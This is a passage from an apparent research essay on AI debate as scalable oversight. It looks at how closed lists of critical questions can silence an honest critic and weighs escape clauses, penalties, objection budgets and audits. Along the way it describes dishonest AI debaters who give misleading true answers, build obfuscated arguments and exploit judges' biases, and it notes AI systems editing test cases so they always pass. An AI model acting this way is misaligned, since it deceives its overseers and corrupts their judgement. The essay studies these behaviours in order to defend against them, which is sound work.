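Kovařík and Carey also suggest a practical test. If the result depends heavily on which debater speaks last, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. But the test wouldn't reveal the problem in the bridge debate, since Bob has nothing useful to say whether he speaks first or last.

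The judge in their model doesn't account for debaters choosing their statements strategically. A more suspicious judge would trust Alice less but still couldn't tell from her answers whether the bridge was sound, because an honest Alice would give the same six answers about a sound bridge. Even a perfect reasoner would have to rely on how often such claims are true.

Another of their examples supports restricting challenges. A dishonest debater can raise a problem that looks serious, and the honest debater has to use a turn explaining why it isn't. With enough of these distractions, the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression that may be wrong. A closed list would exclude many distractions, but when nobody knows the answer to a question yet, the list's designer can't be sure that it doesn't also exclude something the answer depends on.

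### Rules that silenced honest debaters

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes something similar in early experiments with people. Two debaters argued about a physics problem, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers chose judges who did well on a short test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the harder problems would be difficult for them.

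The dishonest debaters often avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. The researchers responded with a stricter format in which each debater stated a set of claims and could object to the other's. The next round covered only one claim and the objection to it, and whoever won the final round won the debate.

In this format, a dishonest debater could make claims that were each true but misleading together, like Alice's six answers. The honest debater had to pick one claim to dispute, so they couldn't address the overall impression. Barnes and Christiano therefore added another question to every round, asking which answer was better given everything in that round. An honest debater could pick this question and explain what was misleading.

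They changed another rule for a similar reason. An honest debater might know that two claims couldn't both be true but not know which was false. Giving each a probability of 50 percent didn't express that the claims conflicted. Under the new rule, the debater could say that the first claim was 50 percent likely, and that the second had no chance of being true if the first was.

So restrictive rules have kept honest debaters from expressing what they knew. But Barnes and Christiano don't say how often the misleading claims won or how well the extra question worked, and their rules restricted debaters to disputing one claim at a time, not which questions a critic could ask. Evasion in freer debates led to the stricter format, which shows why a designer might want restrictions.

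There is also some evidence that a debater can find arguments whose flaws are hard to attack. Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics problem they studied. To defend a false claim F, a debater can pick a related statement A that is about 50 percent likely to be true, then assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and the debater can defend each in the same way. Obfuscation hides the mistake from both debaters, whereas with a closed list Bob may know exactly where the mistake is but be unable to point it out.

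### Whether the judge would notice

The premise about the judge is the least certain of the four. A judge who has worked on building disputes might well ask where the test results came from without Bob's help. But debate is meant for judges who miss things because they lack expertise, care or time, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). A developer who expects the judge to spot unlisted flaws without help has less reason to hold a debate.

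Judges may find expert testimony particularly hard to resist. Godden and Walton note that courts call experts when judges and juries lack the knowledge to weigh the evidence themselves, so judges and juries are likely to defer to the experts. Walton adds that a clever speaker can exploit this deference by making anyone who questions an expert look presumptuous.

Even an unrestricted critic can't always make up for a weak judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate did better than a single AI arguing its case only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that manipulative rhetoric shifted people's verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. These results are about how judges respond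 to what debaters say, so they don't show how often a judge would notice something nobody mentions.

### Limits on a trained critic

The DeepMind experiment also shows the risk of giving a critic too much freedom. Kenton and colleagues trained the same model to play both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised the solution. In early runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques became much longer and he won almost every debate. Limiting him to between 50 and 150 words prevented this. With the limit, Alice reached a peak accuracy of 74.7 percent on new problems, compared with 72.6 percent for training without Bob and 77.3 percent for training on the correct answers. She kept most of that accuracy as training continued.

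Some restrictions on critics can make a debate better. Brown-Cohen and Kenton found that Bob, the critic, still used bold type, capital letters and exaggerated claims about "irrefutable" flaws. But they worry that the limit on Bob may also keep him from making substantive criticisms, so that the judge misses subtle flaws. The experiment didn't measure how often this happened.

A word limit restricts Bob much less than a closed list does, because he can still object to anything if he is brief. He needs only about a dozen words to say that the builder tested forty samples and withheld the ten weak ones.

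None of these experiments directly tested a closed list of critical questions. A direct test could train the same two debaters twice with the same judge, on questions with known answers, first with free criticism and then with only the listed questions. The researchers would need to measure Alice's accuracy throughout training, because the model with no opponent in the DeepMind experiment improved before it got worse. A closed list might similarly look safe until Alice had learned which arguments it doesn't cover.

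## Escape clauses for flaws the list does not name

In the bridge example, where a builder withheld ten weak steel samples from five honest engineers, Bob knows what is wrong but isn't allowed to say it. An escape clause would let him say it, or would limit the damage if he can't. The eight clauses below are worded as rules that a designer could add to a closed list.

| Clause | Rule | Basis so far |
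|---|---|---|
| Catch-all question | After any argument, Bob may ask whether anything else keeps its premises from supporting its conclusion. | McCarthy's general clause for plans |
| General question placed last | Once, at the end of the debate, Bob may ask a question that fits any argument. | Yu and Zenker's list, with a few examples outside debate |
| Dispute over the scheme | Bob may argue that Alice's argument follows another scheme, and use that scheme's questions. | Godden and Walton's view of classification |
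| Free-form objection | Bob may describe any flaw in his own words, but he has to prove it. | Experiments with critics who had no list |
| Budget | Bob may make a fixed number of free-form objections. | A theorem about a protocol with one objection |
| Motion | Either debater may propose a change to the rules during the debate. | A formal model |
| No decision | The judge may decline to accept a claim even if Bob has lost every point. | Legal practice and a proposed protocol |
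| Audit | After the debate, auditors look for flaws the list missed and add questions about them. | Reform of court rules |

Of the eight, only free criticism has been tested in experiments with AI debaters. Nobody appears to have tested any of them as an addition to a closed list, so the judgements below about abuse and burden are mostly inferences.

### Open questions

Alice's six answers about the engineer were all true, but if Bob asks the catch-all question of whether anything else is wrong with the argument, she must either mention the ten weak samples or lie.

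If the rule lets her "no" end the exchange, the judge has learned nothing, because an honest Alice defending a sound bridge would also say no. If the rule lets Bob contradict her, he can produce the ten results. Godden and Walton would presumably allow this, since they require the questioner to show that an answer is unsatisfactory. But a catch-all question that lets the questioner dispute the answer is in effect a free-form objection, and it needs the same safeguards.

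A dishonest Bob can ask the catch-all question about every argument without a flaw in mind. Adding it as a seventh question after every argument raises the earlier maximum of 258 questions to 7 + 49 + 343 = 399.

Letting Bob ask a general question only once, at the end, raises it to 259. But the wording of the question affects which flaws he can raise. Yu and Zenker's "Are there other arguments against the claim?" would let Bob argue that the bridge will fail because ten samples were weak, but it wouldn't help if he knew only that the builder had thrown results away unread. Their question "Can anyone offer further relevant data?" covers both cases.

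The last place has drawbacks too. By then the judge has heard six good answers and may have made up their mind. A dishonest Bob could also save a misleading point for the end, so Alice needs a turn to reply.

### Disputing the scheme

Godden and Walton call the classification of an argument a kind of hypothesis, which must be checked against the available information throughout the argument's analysis and evaluation. They add that an arguer may deliberately misuse a scheme, or may want to avoid the commitments that come with it. A debate that follows their view shouldn't accept Alice's label just because she chose it.

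This clause would help when Alice cites the site foreman instead of the engineers. If Bob can show that her argument is really an appeal to expertise, he may use the consistency question to mention the two engineers who called the bridge unsafe.

The clause helps Bob less against Alice's first argument, which really is an appeal to expert opinion. Bob could try challenging the engineers' own reasoning. They reasoned from thirty samples to all the steel in the bridge, and a list for arguments from samples would presumably include a question about how the sample was picked. Alice can reply that she is relying on the engineers' word and hasn't made that argument herself. The judge would then have to decide whether Bob may question reasoning that Alice only relies on.

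A designer could spare the judge most disputes about labels by letting Bob use the questions for every scheme that plausibly fits. For the foreman, that means three questions for position to know and six for expert opinion, with some overlap. This gives a dishonest Bob a few more ways to stall, but Bob still can't raise a subject that no list mentions, even if he is honest.

### An objection in Bob's own words

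A free-form objection could work like this:

1. Bob describes a flaw, says which step of Alice's argument it breaks, and gives his evidence.
2. Alice replies once.
3. The judge upholds the objection only if Bob has shown that the flaw probably exists and breaks that step.

Putting the burden of proof on Bob matches how Godden and Walton treat exceptions and questions that work as objections.

If Bob has the laboratory's record of all forty tests, he should win. If he only knows that the builder discarded some results, he can still win, because he only has to show that the engineers' opinion is unreliable, not that the bridge will fall. But if he can't document what the builder did, his objection fails even though he is right.

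This clause covers the most flaws and is the easiest to abuse. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for AI systems learning to exploit a judge's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases. A dishonest Bob who may say anything has more ways to do this than one who must pick from six questions. The burden of proof restrains him only if the judge enforces it.

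The finding in that paper's title also means that the clause's value may depend on the judge. A weaker model that doesn't revise its verdicts after a debate would gain little from hearing about the ten samples. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of weak judges. It compares debate with a single model arguing its case and with a judge who sees only the answer, in subjects with checkable answers. Neither paper tests an objection that falls outside a set list.

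### The effect of a penalty

One way to discourage bad objections is to penalise Bob when the judge rejects them. Suppose he gains W if the judge upholds his objection and loses L if the judge rejects it, both measured from what he would get by staying silent. If his chance of success is p, his expected gain is

pW − (1 − p)L.

This is positive only if

p > L / (W + L).

If L = W, Bob objects only when his chance of success is above 50 percent. If L = 3W, he objects only when it is above 75 percent. The table shows his expected gain from four objections, using invented chances of success.

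| Objection | Chance of success | Expected gain if L = W | Expected gain if L = 3W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another question about the engineer's honesty, to stall | 5% | −0.90W | −2.80W |
| The five engineers' agreement proves little, because they shared their data | 60% | +0.20W | −0.60W |
| The builder withheld ten results, and here is the laboratory's record | 95% | +0.90W | +0.80W |
| A false but persuasive story about the engineer | 80% | +0.60W | +0.20W |

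Both penalties deter stalling. The larger one also deters the correct objection about shared data, which is hard to explain to someone who isn't used to thinking about probability. Neither deters the false story, because Bob's choice depends on whether he expects to convince the judge.

Alice can also use the threshold to work out which flaws are safe to include. If L = W, Bob stays silent about any unlisted flaw that he has less than an even chance of explaining to the judge. If L = 3W, he stays silent unless his chance is at least three in four, so Alice can use more flaws.

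A penalty doesn't have to be large to deter stalling. If a stalling objection has a 5 percent chance of success, Bob loses on average by raising it once L is more than W/19. If L = W/4, he gains on average from any objection with more than a 20 percent chance of success, so the objection about shared data is well worth making. A designer might have to raise the penalty if delay itself is valuable to Bob, for instance because the judge gets tired.

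Even a small penalty can deter a critic who knows that a flaw exists but can't find it, as in the obfuscated arguments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe. A critic who has to guess which of ten claims is false will object only if L, the penalty for a wrong objection, is less than W/9, where W is the reward for a correct one.

If the debate is zero-sum, Alice gains whatever Bob loses, so she can benefit from planting something that looks like a flaw but has a good explanation. A strong critic will usually see the trap, but a weak one may learn to stop objecting.

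### A fixed number of objections

A budget limits the number of objections without penalizing anyone. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol for tasks with step-by-step instructions. The protocol in effect gives Bob a budget of one objection, because the whole debate depends on the one step he disputes. If he disputes none, Alice wins.

Bob loses the debate if he stays silent, so a failed objection leaves him no worse off. L is therefore zero, and any objection with a chance of success is worth making. But he can object only once, so he has a reason to choose his best objection.

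A single objection is enough in that protocol because a wrong answer always contains a wrong step that the judge can check, but explaining the ten missing samples may take more than one attempt. Suppose attempts are independent, and each has a 60 percent chance of success when the flaw is real and a 10 percent chance when the claim is true.

| Budget | Chance that a real flaw comes out | Chance that a true claim falls |
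|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 3 | 94% | 27% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 65% |

With these numbers, a budget of two or three seems sensible. The table probably overstates how quickly extra attempts help, because attempts before the same judge won't be fully independent. A judge who doesn't understand an objection the first time may not understand it the second time.

The limit on Bob's objections should apply to each debate separately. If he had ten objections to use across a hundred debates, Alice could save her worst arguments until he had run out.

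A small budget also keeps debates short enough to follow. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that a debate can grow until a human can't follow it, and proposes that the models work out their disagreement together and the judge verify the result. This could spare the judge many honest misunderstandings, but a deceptive Alice may have no reason to agree that the builder hid anything.

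### The residual exception in American evidence law

American courts have long used a list with an escape clause. Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside court and offered as evidence that it is true. Courts normally exclude it, partly because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. The Federal Rules of Evidence list many exceptions, such as business records, and Rule 807, the residual exception, admits some statements that fit none of them.

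Sonenshein and Fabens-Lassen, in *Has the Residual Exception Swallowed the Hearsay Rule?*, trace the residual exception to a case about a courthouse clock tower that collapsed in Selma, Alabama, in 1957. The county claimed on its insurance, but the insurer blamed the building's structure and offered as evidence a 1901 newspaper article about a fire in the tower. The county objected that "[y]ou cannot cross-examine a newspaper", and the article fitted no existing exception to the hearsay rule. An appeals court still upheld its use in 1961, because the source was reliable and no other evidence could prove the insurer's argument.

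The committee that drafted the federal rules wrote that it would be "presumptuous" to pass on the hearsay rule to later generations as "a closed system". *Expanding (or Just Fixing) the Residual Exception to the Hearsay Rule* (Capra, 2017) quotes this remark and gives two reasons why Congress accepted a residual exception. Some reliable statements would fit no listed exception, and courts might otherwise stretch the listed ones to admit them. Bob stretches a listed question, much as those courts might, when he reads the backup evidence question broadly enough to cover the withheld samples.

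The current text is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2019) and took effect on 1 December 2019. A party who wants to use the exception has to meet three conditions:

- The statement has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, given all the circumstances in which the speaker made it and any corroborating evidence.
- It does more to prove the point than any other evidence the party could obtain through reasonable efforts.
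- The other side has had reasonable written notice of the statement's substance and the speaker's name, and so a fair opportunity to respond. A court can excuse late notice for good cause.

Before 2019, the rule required guarantees of trustworthiness "equivalent" to those of the listed exceptions. *CRE 807* (McConnell and Lee, 2025), a memo about Colorado's version of the rule, reproduces the federal committee's reasons for dropping this test. The listed exceptions rely on different kinds of guarantee, and one isn't based on reliability, so judges could choose whichever comparison they liked. Capra describes a court that admitted evidence of job offers by comparing it to ancient documents, whose exception equates age with reliability. Another court excluded consumer complaints by comparing them to what patients tell their doctors.

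The amendment also fixed other problems. Courts had disagreed about whether corroborating evidence counted and whether the exception covered statements that narrowly missed a listed exception. Some courts had refused to excuse late notice, however good the reason. The committee had first considered widening the exception, but practising lawyers worried about giving judges more discretion, and academics worried about undermining the listed exceptions. The committee kept the requirement that the statement do more to prove the point than other available evidence, so that nobody could use the clause to erode the list.

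Experts disagree about whether the clause was too wide or too narrow. Sonenshein and Fabens-Lassen complain that many courts quote Congress's intention that the clause be used "very rarely" and then admit hearsay freely. Capra, the committee's reporter, favoured a mild expansion. In one of his examples, a prisoner said that a guard had beaten him, and a witness gave a sworn statement but was too afraid of reprisals to testify. The courts excluded the statement because two other prisoners had given similar evidence, although the witness had seen the event from a better position. McConnell and Lee, however, found no significant difficulty in 35 years of Colorado Supreme Court decisions under a rule much like the old federal one.

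A debate could borrow some of this. Bob would have to tell Alice his objection and his evidence before she replied. The judge would decide directly whether he had shown a flaw, without comparing it to the listed flaws. In court, parties must consider the listed exceptions before using the residual one, but the court doesn't have to find that none of them applies. Similarly, Bob wouldn't have to ask all six questions before using the clause, but he couldn't use it for a point that a listed question plainly covers.

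Borrowing the requirement that the evidence be better than any alternative would be a mistake, because Alice could use it to argue that Bob should have relied on a weaker listed challenge.

The comparison with hearsay fails in some important ways. Rule 807 lets a party present more evidence, which the other side can still attack with arguments of its own choosing, whereas a closed list restricts the attack itself. In a jury trial, a judge decides whether the jury may hear a hearsay statement, and the jury then decides whether to believe it. In an AI debate, one weak judge usually does both jobs and can't forget a persuasive accusation after ruling it out. During training, a model can also try thousands of arguments against the same rule, which lawyers can't do. So a clause that works tolerably well in court could still fail against an AI debater.

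### Motions to change the rules

One model in computational dialectics, the formal study of argument and dispute, lets a debater propose changing part of the protocol during a dispute. The opponent can contest the proposal, and if the proposer establishes it, it takes effect like a point of order. Some proposals undermine themselves. A simple example might be a motion to abolish motions, since its authority comes from the rule it removes.

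In the bridge debate, Bob could move to add the question "Did the expert see all the test results?" To show why it matters, he would have to mention the ten missing samples, so the judge would learn about them even if the motion failed, just as they would from an ordinary free-form objection. The motion's advantage is that, if it passes, the question also applies to any other expert Alice cites.

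Both debaters can abuse motions. Bob could stall by proposing one new question after another, and Alice could move to delete the consistency question when two engineers dissent. A designer can prevent deletions by allowing only motions that add questions, and reduce stalling by allowing each debater one motion. The rules about motions should probably stay fixed, or the debaters could argue about those as well.

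Ruling on a motion is hard for the judge, who already struggles to understand steel testing and must now also decide whether a question would make a good rule. Prakken's *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* separates an argumentation phase, in which a neutral adjudicator mostly mediates, from a decision phase, in which the adjudicator decides the dispute. A debate could go further and have a second judge rule on motions. This would protect the main judge from accusations that the second judge thinks irrelevant, but the main judge would then hear Bob's point about the samples only if his motion passed.

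### Leaving the matter undecided

The judge could also be allowed to answer "not established" even when Bob has lost every exchange. Juries already have a similar freedom. As Godden and Walton note, they needn't accept a lawyer's argument just because nobody challenged it.

This right doesn't expose any flaw, so the judge still has to rely on how often claims with such answers are false. Suppose approving an unsafe bridge is ten times as bad as rejecting a safe one. The judge should then reject the bridge if the chance that it is unsafe is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

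By this standard, the judge in the earlier example should accept claims that pass the list while only about 1 percent of them are false, but reject them all once Alice has learned to evade the list and 20 percent are false. Rejecting every claim would prevent a disaster, but it would also block every sound bridge and give Alice no reason during training to prefer true claims to false ones.

The result depends partly on how the designer scores an undecided debate. If it counts as a win for Bob, he can win just by confusing the judge. If it counts as a draw, he gains less from confusion, though a dishonest Bob who expects to lose would still prefer a draw.

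In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer withholds acceptance by default. Acceptance depends only on passed checks, and each check has a bounded chance of passing a false claim. For example, if a false claim has at most a 20 percent chance of passing each of three independent checks, it has at most a 0.8 percent chance of passing all three. Walton's six questions have no such bound when Alice can choose her argument, since her claim about the bridge passes all six every time.

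A default can also apply to one kind of argument. Kenton and colleagues told the judge in their mathematics debates to reject any solution that relies on an advanced result without proving it completely, because Alice might cite results that don't exist. The judge decides which results count as advanced. In the bridge debate, a similar rule could reject any appeal to laboratory tests unless Alice supplies the full record. This would expose the missing samples without any objection from Bob. But a designer would have to think of incomplete records in advance, just as they would to add a seventh question to the list.

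### Audits after the debate

An audit can find flaws that neither the designer nor the judge thought of. Auditors would recheck some claims that judges had accepted, with more time and perhaps later evidence. If they discovered the ten samples, they would add a question about whether the expert saw all the results. The new question would come too late for the first bridge, and Alice could still look for another gap in the list.

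How long a gap stays open depends on what share of accepted claims the auditors check. If they check 1 percent at random and always recognise a flaw, the chance that they miss every one of 100 uses of a trick is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. For 300 uses, it is about 5 percent. On average, they first catch the trick on its hundredth use. Checking 10 percent of claims would lower that average to the tenth use, but it would take ten times the work.

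A hundred successes during training could be enough to teach Alice the trick. Li and colleagues mention that AI systems in slightly misconfigured software engineering environments often edit the test cases to always pass instead of solving the problem. Someone who notices this can repair the environment, but by then training may have rewarded the cheating many times.

Free-form objections would make audits easier, because each one that a judge upholds indicates a possible gap in the list. The drafters of the residual exception similarly hoped it would help the law develop. Audits don't add to the judge's work in the current debate, but each new question makes later debates longer. If Bob may suggest questions, he could propose ones that honest proponents find hard to answer, so the auditors should test each new question on true claims before adding it to the list.

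Auditors could also correct the penalty for rejected objections. Suppose L = 3W, and auditors recheck two-thirds of the objections that judges reject and refund the penalty when Bob was right. If they can follow arguments that the judge couldn't, Bob loses only W on average when a correct objection is rejected. His threshold for correct objections falls from 75 percent to 50 percent, so he would now raise the objection about the engineers' shared data. A stalling critic would still face the full penalty.
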